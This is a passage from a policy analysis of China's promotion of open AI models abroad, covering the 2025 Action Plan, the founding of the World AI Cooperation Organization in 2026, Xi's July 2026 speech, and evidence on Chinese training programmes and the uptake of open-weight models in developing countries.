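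| An international agreement to withhold some weights | "widely recognized safety governance framework" (point 10) | "assist the Global South in truly accessing and utilizing AI" (point 4) | Well if developing countries help to write it |

The only restriction that clearly goes against the plan's purpose is keeping the best models at home to gain an advantage. A government that did this would probably not admit it and would instead call the models sensitive, a claim the plan does not require it to support with evidence. Unless China published its test results, other governments would struggle to tell a safety measure from a commercial one. The plan may therefore affect how Chinese officials justify restrictions more than whether they impose them.

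### The American plan of 23 July

Three days before the Shanghai plan, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which also favoured open models. According to AGORA's copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), open models would free start-ups from depending on one supplier, let governments keep sensitive data to themselves, and let academics run rigorous experiments. Chinese diplomats could have used the same arguments. The White House also wanted "leading open models founded on American values", because models that became global standards would have "geostrategic value".

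The Trump AI plan's support for open-sourcing was unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from American knowledge, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) explained the support as part of an effort to challenge China's lead in open models.

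The American plan was clearer than the Chinese one about releasing models. It described the decision as "fundamentally up to the developer", which the Chinese plan does not do. It also proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* also points to planned meetings to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

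The Americans did not rule out restrictions either. They asked the Commerce Department's AI centre to work with developers to test the most powerful systems for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Such tests could give a later government grounds to stop a release.

The American plan mostly lists tasks for federal agencies, so a government such as Kenya's has little basis for claiming that Washington promised it open models. China's plan makes a vaguer and weaker commitment to openness, but it addresses the whole world and mentions the Global South by name, so foreign governments are more likely to complain if China changes its policy than if the United States does.

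Under the American plan, groups of companies would assemble export packages of "hardware, models, software, applications, and standards" for countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". Federal agencies would help arrange deals that met American security requirements. Chatham House saw this as an attempt to make partners dependent on American technology, though it thought American open models might help countries such as Britain build their own industries.

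The plan makes its proposals on open models and on exports in separate parts, and it does not require the models in an export package to be open. An open-weight model would weaken the tie that the packages are meant to create, because a country could download it without joining the alliance or buying American chips.

China did not ask countries to join an alliance in return for its help. China-US Focus' *US and Chinese AI Strategies* described its approach as a bid for soft power (influence through attraction) with "fewer ideological strings attached". Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* argued that China wanted to fill a gap left by the United States, which discussed international governance mainly as a place to counter Chinese influence. If China took a larger role in the UN, more governments would also be able to remind it of its promises.

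Analysts disagree about how different the American and Chinese plans are. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* contrasts American competition with Chinese collaboration. Another Just Security article finds that both governments were racing for world market share, using open models and state-backed exports. The second view fits the details better, given the trade events in point 12 of China's plan.

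*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) also treats open models as a source of influence for both countries, and recommends more American support for them to counter China. It describes both plans as calls to develop open models. This overstates the Chinese text, which refers to communities, platforms and documentation, though it fairly describes what Chinese companies were doing.

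Competition from the United States gives China a reason to keep releasing models, regardless of what it has promised. If Chinese developers withheld their models' weights while American developers released theirs, users in developing countries could switch to the American models.

### The AI+ initiative of September 2025

On 23 September 2025, Li Qiang presented a further proposal, the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), at a meeting in New York on China's Global Development Initiative. It calls on all countries to run five campaigns that apply AI to public services, science, industry, culture and training. It does not mention open source or open models, though it does propose developing and sharing AI education resources. The science campaign concerns the use of AI in research but does not specify whose models researchers would use.

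Chinese officials were still interested in open source. A month earlier, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* had set out a domestic AI+ policy, and its American translators highlighted its emphasis on a flourishing open-source ecosystem. Officials may simply have thought the subject did not belong in a short text about applications. But if they had considered open models central to China's appeal abroad, they would probably have mentioned them in New York. The contrast suggests that they saw open source at least partly as industrial policy.

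Liang Zheng, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, read more openness into the initiative than its drafters had written. Liang (2025) said in *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* that AI, and advanced generative models in particular, "should remain a shared resource", and called the initiative itself a public good. The interview shows how a Chinese expert understood the policy, but it does not commit the government to sharing those models.

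### Openness while it suits China

Chinese scholars have since credited the 2025 plan with more than its text contains. *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (Jiang, 2025) presented China as committed to open source. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report by Yao, Jiang and others (2026), counts "the supply of open-source models" among the public goods that China has been providing around the plan. The report comes from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which WAIC launched at the same ceremony as the plan, so it is better evidence of how China wants others to see its policy than of the policy's effects.

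Although their account is favourable, Yao and the other contributors call security risks a "bottom-line issue" and want clear red lines. They also say only that China may be able to help narrow the gap between rich and poor countries if it continues to lower barriers through open source.

Alex He, a senior fellow at the Canadian think tank CIGI, expects China's open-source policy to depend more on competition than on safety. In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, he argues that while China is catching up, open models help its companies attract developers abroad and its government win support from developing countries. If Chinese companies took the lead, they would have more to lose by releasing their model weights, and China might start protecting its technology instead of spreading it.

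On this view, the exceptions in the 2025 plan matter because officials can use them when their interests change. The prediction is hard to test because the models that give China a lead are also likely to have the most dangerous abilities. Officials could withhold these models either to protect that lead or to prevent harm.

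## The World AI Cooperation Organization

Neither the 2025 Action Plan nor the Chinese proposals before it legally bound any government. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other states signed a more formal agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. WAICO is meant to be a permanent body through which developing countries can seek training, technology and partners. Its official programme encourages a shared open-source "ecosystem", but no published account of the agreement mentions a duty to release model weights.

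### From proposal to agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at WAIC in July 2025. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, according to *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета. In November 2025, Xi Jinping took up the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. By June 2026, China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

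The whole process took less than a year. Governments rarely agree so quickly to rules that would constrain them, so the speed suggests that the agreement requires little of its members.

### Who signed and who did not

Most of the 29 original members were from Africa (ten) or Asia (twelve), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more governments signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

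| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
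| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

In November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organization had 38 founding members, one more than the table shows, but did not list them (Xinhua).

The table does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or any member of the European Union. India, which belongs with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies and has the largest population of any developing country, is also missing, as are Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Thailand is not a signatory either, although its prime minister spoke at the conference.

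Governments seem to have been more willing to attend the conference than to join WAICO. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). China's 2024 UN resolution had 143 co-sponsors, almost four times WAICO's membership. Liberia and Sierra Leone were among the first to sponsor that resolution but have not signed the WAICO agreement.

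Brazil and Kenya had also sponsored the American AI resolution of March 2024, so the members are not simply an anti-American camp. The members want different things from the organization. Russia hopes to be a supplier, and its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets.

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, including wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. Both remarks come from an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, so the wording may not be exact.

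### What the agreement contains

WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". "Independent" means that it is outside the UN system, so the General Assembly cannot give it instructions.

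RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists three main functions for the organization: harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems from different countries work together, and supporting an open-source ecosystem. It also names wider access to AI technologies and services as an objective. The RCC is a communications body of post-Soviet states, and six of its members signed the agreement.

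State broadcaster China Central Television (2026) reported that the agreement also covers WAICO's organs, decision-making and membership conditions, but neither its report nor the foreign ministry's account explained any of these provisions. Three missing details matter particularly for open models.

China's influence over WAICO depends partly on the organization's voting rule, its funding, and whether its decisions bind members or only advise them. Any member could block a proposal if WAICO decides by consensus, while under majority voting the many countries that use Chinese models could outvote China. A body that depends on Chinese money would find it hard to criticize Chinese export policy. A binding majority vote could in principle force China to accept a rule on model weights, so China is unlikely to have proposed such a system.

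### Signed, but not yet operating

A signature usually shows that a government intends to join a treaty. The government then has to ratify or accept it under its own law, and the treaty takes effect when enough states have done so. After that, members have to appoint a head, hire staff and agree on a budget.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision published in full by Xinhua. Three days later, Guo said China was the first to ratify it. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) presented the ratification, less than four months after the signing, as proof of China's commitment and argued that AI governance could not wait.

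A Russian government order published in July authorized signing the agreement, according to the parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). On 18 November the broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported that the government had accepted the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China. That instruction suggests that the Chinese government keeps the official record of which countries have joined.

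In November, Guo described WAICO as a body that China was still setting up and had yet to get running. He did not announce a head, a budget or a date for the agreement to take effect. As of early December 2026, WAICO has a treaty, a host city and at least two governments that have completed their domestic procedures, but there is no sign yet of staff or programmes. Chinese officials call all 38 signatories "founding members", which can make the organization sound further along than it is.

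### Open source in WAICO's programme

China Central Television, citing unnamed officials, described three priorities for WAICO. The first is to build capacity through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. These are meant to make AI technology and services easier to obtain, so that developing countries benefit equally.

WAICO's second priority is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. As part of this, it will "encourage" the joint building of an open-source ecosystem (鼓励共建开源生态), alongside scientific and industrial cooperation. The third priority is to support the UN Charter, the Global Digital Compact and a fairer system of AI governance.

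Placing open source under the second heading makes it as much a part of trade and industrial policy as of aid. An ecosystem could include programming tools, datasets, websites and the people who maintain them, as well as models. WAICO could therefore build one from older or smaller models while Chinese companies kept their best weights private. The first priority does not require released weights either, because a developing country can obtain AI "services" through an API.

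For governments wary of joining, the broadcaster also relayed assurances that membership would not affect their cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" (不必要的) constraints on their AI development.

A government that also buys American chips or models has good reason to want the first assurance. The second is more ambiguous. It is a promise that WAICO will not become a regulator that holds members back, but the word "unnecessary" leaves room for limits that members consider necessary, such as a ban on releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The second assurance also protects a country's own AI development without promising that anyone else will supply that country with a model.

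### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi announced WAICO's creation the day after the signing, in his first speech at the conference. He made four broad recommendations (full text of the speech, 2026), and the first two have conflicting implications for open models.

The first was to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" as part of innovation and economic growth. Xi used the mild verb "encourage", as the Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative had, and he did not mention model weights. But his words had more force because he said them in person, in front of foreign leaders, in the same month that Reuters reported official talks about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models.

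Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China also found the endorsement notable, because observers had been asking how long Chinese companies could keep releasing models as training costs and the danger of misuse grew. Writing in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from the Stanford-based project DigiChina, Schaefer concluded that China was not ready to abandon open source, because the popularity of its models gave it a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

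Xi's second recommendation was to keep AI "secure and controllable". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always stay under human control. Near the end of the speech, he asked for better measures to "forestall loss of control".

These safeguards work much better for closed models, which a developer can switch off in an emergency. Since nobody can recall released weights, a government that took Xi's instructions seriously would want to do most of its checking before release. Schaefer expected the speech to lead to more pre-release testing and stricter rules on what Chinese providers may release.

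Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, wrote in the same forum that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. But she cautioned that he may not share many AI safety researchers' worry that an advanced system might pursue goals its makers never intended. "Controllability" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Officials could therefore cite the speech to justify restrictions made for these other reasons.

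Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a modest but real change in how Chinese leaders discuss AI safety. They used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI, Lu wrote, and treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind American ones. Now that the gap has narrowed, they have more reason to show foreign audiences that they take the danger seriously. On this account, the progress that makes Chinese models attractive abroad also increases the pressure to restrict them.

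Xi added that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. The obvious target is the United States, which has defended its chip controls on security grounds. But the principle would apply equally to China if it kept a general-purpose model at home, citing security. Chinese officials could reply that limiting a truly dangerous model does not overstretch the concept. They would find it harder to defend a limit that protected only China's own security or technological lead, because Xi had criticized putting one country's security first.

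Xi said that governments must prevent "new historical injustice in AI" by helping the Global South with capacity-building. This less noticed phrase may be his most useful one for developing countries, because a government that lost access to new Chinese models could say that China was helping to create the injustice he had warned about.

### What Xi pledged

Xi made three specific pledges, none of which involves releasing a model:

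- 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training and seminars over five years
- centres for international cooperation on AI applications with six groups of countries: BRICS, the African Union, the Arab League, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the regional associations of Southeast Asia and of Latin America and the Caribbean
- use of MAZU, China's AI weather-warning system, for 30 countries.

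The training pledge averages 1,000 places a year, a clear increase on the two seminars for about 180 people that China reported in the first ten months after the UN resolution. But roughly 130 developing countries are eligible, so each would get only seven or eight places a year on average. This could help a ministry learn to choose and manage AI systems, but it would not create a national workforce of AI engineers.

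Xi made the pledges on China's behalf and offered them to developing countries generally, so a country need not join WAICO to benefit. The regional centres could even reach India, through BRICS, and Singapore, through ASEAN, both important countries absent from WAICO. Offering these benefits to non-members weakens the incentive to join, but lets China extend its influence before the organization opens.

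Through MAZU, China can provide what it calls a public good without giving up control. Xi promised to "enable 30 countries to use" the system, which China could do by running it as a service. A flood warning is just as valuable to a village whether or not its government holds the model's weights. Holding them would matter if China later changed the system's terms or stopped supporting it.

### The 2026 cooperation plan

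On the day of Xi's speech, China's state planning agency and other departments published the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development. It covers data, computing power, ecosystems, industrial uses, training, rules and standards, governance, and AI ethics. According to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026), the section on ecosystems calls for "broader sharing of open-source AI ecosystems", and the plan also seeks better access to data and more inclusive computing services.

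The wording resembles the 2025 Action Plan, which supported open-source communities and platforms without calling for the release of model weights. Sharing an ecosystem could mean inviting foreign programmers to contribute to Chinese projects, translating documentation, or adapting released models to Chinese chips. All of these would help users abroad, and some would also help Chinese chip and cloud companies. A shared ecosystem would be much less attractive if Chinese companies stopped adding new models to it, but the phrase sets no standard for how good or recent those models must be.

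The same planning agency reportedly took part in the talks on restricting foreign access to advanced models. Its officials may see no contradiction in promoting an open-source ecosystem while keeping some of the best models out of it.

Another part of the plan offers "public scientific goods" to the Global South. Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) places this offer in an initiative on research governance and the UN's development goals, so the phrase seems more likely to mean datasets, research results or scientific tools than general-purpose language models. The plan also proposes coordinating technical standards and sharing good practice in AI safety.

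Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) notes that the plan never names WAICO, but calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". The plan and WAICO's agenda overlap considerably, covering training, standards, industrial uses and an open-source ecosystem. But the plan is a Chinese government document, and the other WAICO members have not adopted it. If WAICO's first work programme simply repeats the plan, that would be good evidence that those members have little say.

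### Guterres's endorsement

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. According to Caixin Global, he praised China's development of open-source models as valuable for the world and said open source was essential to making AI accessible. Xinhua reported that he also called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative.

Chinese diplomats can now cite praise from the head of the UN when they present open models as a public good. Other governments could quote the same praise to China if it stopped releasing them. The praise is not UN policy, which only member states can set, and their 2024 resolution mentioned the risks of open models as well as the benefits.

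Guterres asked for openness, affordable computing power, more training, and governance standards that countries would mutually recognize. The standards would cover how to test models, identify risks and assign liability for harm. He could consistently support most open releases but oppose releasing a model that failed such tests.

He also said that every nation needs "a seat at the table" in AI governance. WAICO so far includes about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, and the UN has been developing its own AI initiatives. Ten days before the WAICO signing, it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where Guterres promoted a global fund for skills, data and computing power, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an essay collection from the Asia Society, an American organization (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026). More than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN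 network for AI capacity-building.

### Rival institution, aid channel or sales network

Critics of WAICO see it as a way to spread Chinese rules. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, collects the views of three experts. One of them, Michael Caster of the free-expression organization ARTICLE 19, argued that China wants to build a system of governance free of international human rights law. He wrote that WAICO can help do this without replacing other institutions. By training officials, setting standards and coordinating research, he argued, it can gradually change which practices governments regard as normal, and its members can then promote those practices elsewhere.

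That is a reasonable account of how such organizations gain influence, but WAICO has not yet trained anyone or set a standard. Caster himself called China's leadership bid "more aspirational than impactful" for now. Still, his concern has some support. The public descriptions of the agreement mention the UN Charter but not human rights, although the 2024 UN resolution had called for AI that respects them.

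Veronika Blablová, a CEIAS researcher, doubted in the same collection that setting norms was the right place to start. She saw WAICO mostly as a "container" for AI projects China was already running with individual countries. She suggested that Chinese standards might spread more through the models and infrastructure members adopt than through WAICO documents. She also found the offer well timed, because American policy on foreign access to advanced models had changed abruptly during 2026, making China look like the steadier partner.

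Blablová's argument implies that China's reputation for reliability is one of WAICO's main attractions. If China suddenly limited model releases, it would damage that reputation even if it broke no written promise. China therefore has a practical reason to announce any limits early and apply them predictably.

Analysts who see WAICO as part of a commercial strategy disagree about whether it can be profitable. Schaefer expected the organization to push developing countries toward China's "AI stack" of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told CEIAS that no company can charge a lasting premium for an open-weight model, so Chinese developers could lead the world in technology and still lack the money to continue.

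The two arguments are compatible if developers profit from something other than the model itself. A user who downloads a Chinese model for free may still rent Chinese servers to run it, and Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue from running models for foreign customers. That income gives them a reason to keep serving those customers, but not necessarily to publish their weights. WAICO has announced no money for training models, so it could do little if developers decided that free release had become too expensive.

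Laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and that Alibaba had taken a more closed approach to some models for business reasons. Companies have obvious reasons to say this to an American visitor. But if they are right, whether Chinese models stay open depends more on the companies' finances than on Xi's speeches.

More sympathetic observers stress what developing countries could gain. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, pointed out that most governments have no leading AI laboratory, and that China's promise to protect them from exclusion probably matters more to them than to Washington. But she also expected China to put its political preferences before its promises of equality, and could not imagine it supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model.

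Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, compared two readings of WAICO. In the competitive reading, China wants to set standards and make countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the complementary reading, WAICO would provide much the same training and computing power that Guterres wants to fund. Graylin thought the competitive reading was right about China's intentions and the complementary reading was right about what WAICO would provide, and recommended that Western governments send observers instead of boycotting it.

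The case for observers is fairly strong, because they would cost little to send and would show how WAICO makes decisions and whether developing countries influence its work. Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before believing that the effort had momentum. Vietnam, Tanzania and others signed at the end of July, but still no major Western democracy did.

### Could WAICO limit the release of weights?

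WAICO's aims include global governance and safety, so members could discuss dangerous open models there. A binding limit on these models looks much less likely, because officials have described the organization as a platform for exchange between equal sovereign states and have promised members that it will not restrict them unnecessarily.

The members' interests also make it harder for WAICO to restrict the release of powerful model weights. Most members have no leading AI developer, so they would give up access to powerful models, while China would give up only the right to release them. China can already restrict its own companies without WAICO. Because the United States and Europe are not members, a WAICO rule would not stop their developers from publishing similar weights, which would greatly reduce its value for safety.

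China might still want the other members' approval for withholding a model. It has called for open source and condemned technological monopolies, so it would look less hypocritical if dozens of developing countries agreed that models of that kind were too dangerous to publish. In return, those countries could ask for guaranteed API access to the withheld model, cheap computing power, or a say in the tests. They would gain a useful service but depend on China to keep it running.

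A common testing standard is more plausible than a ban. WAICO members could agree on how to measure whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. Each government would decide what to do with the results, so none would have to take orders from Shanghai. If most members refused to approve models that failed, the standard would begin to work as a limit without a WAICO vote.

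This approach has some support. WAICO's functions include harmonizing standards, and several of the people Graylin met in Shanghai favoured an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Misuse is the danger that open weights make hardest to prevent, and Graylin expected Chinese officials to be more receptive to proposals about criminal or terrorist misuse than to proposals about AI escaping human control.

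Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, acknowledged at the conference that AI brings cross-border security risks, and insisted that global governance must not marginalize developing countries. Her government might accept a test it had helped to design. Cambodia, which asked in Shanghai for better access to advanced models, would probably want something in return for accepting one.

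## What developing countries receive and use

Chinese AI reaches developing countries through two largely separate channels. The Chinese government offers courses, cooperation centres and finished systems such as weather warnings. Chinese companies publish model weights, which programmers there can download without any government's permission. In its plans since 2024, the government has mostly promised the first kind of help, but China's reputation for openness rests on the published weights.

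### Courses and workshops

In its 2024 capacity-building plan, China promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. By then, it had held three workshops in its main series. The first took place in Shanghai in early September 2024, according to Global Times, about three weeks before China announced the plan.

The second workshop ran for six days at Tsinghua University in May 2025. State broadcaster CGTN's *Foreign officials impressed by China's AI advances at Beijing workshop* (2025) put attendance at 34 countries and international organizations, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put it at nearly 40 countries and regional organizations. Officials and experts from 20 countries attended the third workshop at a Shanghai university that October, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). Thirty-seven countries took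 part in another at Peking University in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).

Other ministries also run courses, and China may count some of them toward the ten. In April 2026 the science ministry held one in Shanghai for 21 people from 12 developing countries, according to a Fudan University centre that supported it (CGAIG, 2026). In June the ministry opened a 15-day course on industrial AI for specialists from ten countries (China Daily, *AI experts from 10 countries attend industrial AI training in Shanghai*, 2026). Both courses came after the 2025 deadline.

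The official totals are hard to reconcile. In May 2025, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, reported more than 180 participants in the first two workshops. A year later, China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026) gave a combined figure of "nearly 200 representatives" for three workshops and four open meetings. The third workshop should have taken the total past 200, so officials probably counted different things.

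Even on the most generous count, the programme would have to grow a great deal to provide the 5,000 training places that Xi pledged in July 2026. At 21 people a course, China would need to run about 48 courses a year for five years. Larger classes or online teaching would make the target easier to meet, though a webinar is worth less to trainees than two weeks with engineers.

All these attendance figures come from Chinese officials, state media or institutions that helped with the courses. The figures probably give a fair idea of the scale, since officials have little reason to understate it, but they do not show what participants did after they went home.

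In October 2026, China released a progress report on the 2024 plan. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's comments on the report, which contain no training totals. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said that every country has a right to the "foundational capabilities for independent AI development", a demanding standard for a programme made up largely of short courses.

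Besides courses, officials from developing countries at the September workshop wanted better access to skilled people, infrastructure, AI models and expertise in governance, according to China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026). Chola Milambo, Zambia's UN ambassador and co-chair of the Group of Friends with China, told the group's May meeting that gaps in computing power, data and finance could widen the divide between rich and poor economies. He added that capacity-building "is not a transfer, but a partnership". At the same meeting, Fu promised regional workshops in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, organized with the UN.

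### Centres and showcase projects

Xi also pledged AI application centres with six groups of countries, though centres already existed for at least two of them. A China-BRICS centre launched a committee of companies in July 2025. The committee's first product was a framework to guide "the global expansion of AI enterprises", according to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). A week after Xi's speech, People's Daily listed a China-ASEAN centre among existing cooperation platforms. The BRICS example suggests that such centres can promote Chinese AI exports as well as provide training.

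The fullest official showcase of finished projects is a yearly casebook, *AI from China Benefits the World*. The state planning agency released the third edition in July 2026. A state information company produced it under the agency's guidance, and its projects cover more than 20 countries, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *Case collection released in Shanghai highlights AI-based global cooperation for mutual benefit* (2026).

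中国一带一路网's *《中国智·惠世界（2026）》案例集发布 诠释全球AI普惠共赢新图景* (2026) summarizes the ten cases in the 2026 edition. They include a smart farm in Brazil, a rubber factory in Malaysia, grid maintenance in Chile, energy saving in Indonesia, weather warnings in Djibouti and a search for medicines in Egypt's Red Sea. The summary describes only one of the ten, a platform for earth scientists, as open source (开源). Two others are a language model at the Winter Olympics in Italy and driverless vehicles in the United Arab Emirates, so the collection documents Chinese exports as much as aid.

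The state-run China News Service (2026) describes how the system irrigates wheat in Brazil. Sensors send soil moisture readings to a screen in a farm building outside Brasília. When a corner of the field gets too dry, Sérgio Sauer, the professor who runs the Brazilian side, marks the area, sets the time to 25 minutes and clicks "start", which opens a valve several kilometres away. The tool is useful to the farm, but using it does not require access to a language model's weights.

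A Malaysian factory had trouble handling irregular blocks of rubber. A Chinese company supplied its own small AI model and precise motor controls, and People's Daily reports that labour costs fell by 20–30%. In Mozambique, a Chinese precision-farming project with drones and satellite navigation covers 5,300 hectares, according to China Daily (2026). The press accounts cite no independent measurement of either result, and the 20–30% saving might reflect only the supplier's best production line.

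Djibouti's weather system is easier to check, because anyone who keeps rainfall records there will be able to compare them with its forecasts. China gave Djibouti a first version of the MAZU early-warning system in July 2025 and an upgrade a year later. *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation* (Feng and Zhang, 2026) reports that the upgrade forecasts weather on a three-kilometre grid instead of a nine-kilometre one, up to three days ahead, with new forecasts every six hours. Djibouti should have the upgrade running by the end of 2026.

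### Downloads, derivatives and usage

The evidence on open-weight models comes from more varied sources, including American ones, but it is no better at showing what happens in developing countries. Most of it concerns Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. *Two Loops* (2026), by Luong, an analyst for a commission that advises the US Congress, adds a count of models built on Alibaba's Qwen family. The boldest claim is in *The Global South's new AI architects* (2026), a Mail & Guardian column by the Pakistani writer Imran Khalid.

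| Figure | Period | What it leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers' models had 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads, American ones 15.8% | August 2024 to August 2025 | Who downloaded the models, and whether they used them | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| 63% of new derivative models had a Chinese base | September 2025 | Private derivatives, and how many people use the public ones | Meinhardt and colleagues |
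| Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives | March 2026 | Whether anyone still uses or maintains them | Luong |
| Chinese open models had nearly 30% of world AI usage | Late 2025 | Any source or method | Mail & Guardian |

China's lead in downloads was narrow. Chinese and American models together made up only about a third of downloads, and the study credited the rest to neither country. The Chinese share of new derivatives was far larger. Programmers apparently found Chinese models particularly good to build on, perhaps because they came in many sizes and under permissive licences.

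Download counts are a poor measure of use. A hospital group might download a model once and use it to serve thousands of patients, while a software company's automated tests download the same file every night. Counts of derivative models have a similar problem, because a student's weekend exercise counts as much as a national translation service.

The figures also don't show where the users are. A model counts as Chinese if its original developer is Chinese, so an adaptation by a Kenyan company and one by a Californian company both add to China's share. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude, partly from anecdotes, that people in many different places have adopted Chinese models. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, has said that the country's open-source communities support over 20 million developers worldwide, but China Daily does not break that number down by country.

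Services such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests to many models, publish statistics on actual use. These statistics cover only the requests sent through each service, so they exclude customers who buy directly from Alibaba or DeepSeek and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. A ministry that used open weights as Chinese diplomats recommend, on its own servers and with its own data, would not be counted.

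Usage figures also don't separate demand for open models from demand for cheap ones. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Luong notes that the two scored the same on a combined index of ability. A start-up in Lagos could reasonably choose the cheaper service without caring whether anyone can download its weights.

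For developing countries, the regional evidence is mostly anecdotal. China Daily reported that Chinese AI companies were seeking business in Nairobi in January 2026. Azamat Karamatov, who heads Uzbekistan's IT Park, told Feng and Zhang that Chinese open-source models help start-ups and universities build products faster. Both accounts are plausible signs of interest, but they appeared in Chinese state media and neither gave a number of users.

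### Sunflower in Uganda and NurAI in Malaysia

Sunflower, a language model for Uganda, came out in October 2025. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built it on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. According to Khalid, farmers can use it to get advice in Luganda, and students can translate their reading into local languages.

Khalid attributes the choice of Qwen to its language coverage. The Qwen models handle more than 100 languages (Luong gives 119 for one version), including some that models trained mainly on English text handle badly. A developer starting from Qwen can spend a small budget on collecting Ugandan text and training the model further. Training a new model would take far more computing power, because it would first have to learn grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge.

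In Malaysia, the company Zetrix AI launched NurAI, a model meant to give answers in keeping with Islamic law. Khalid says its makers refined a Chinese model to fit local religious and cultural standards. The developer of a closed model could offer something similar, but it would decide how far customers could change the answers. Zetrix AI could decide this itself because it had the model's weights.

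Khalid gives no budget or number of users for either project. The figures he does give, 46 million people for Uganda and 340 million for NurAI's market, are the populations that the models might serve. He is also an enthusiast who calls Chinese efficiency "a gift to the global developer community". The examples are good evidence that local developers can build on Chinese weights, but they do little to show that many people benefit.

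Khalid mentions no Chinese government role in either project. There may have been one, but the projects benefited from Alibaba's decision to publish its weights, and developers can build on openly licensed weights without a government's help. Neither project is among the ten in the planning agency's 2026 casebook, whose Malaysian entry is the rubber factory. These two projects best fit the diplomatic language of equal access to AI, but they seem to owe little to the diplomacy.

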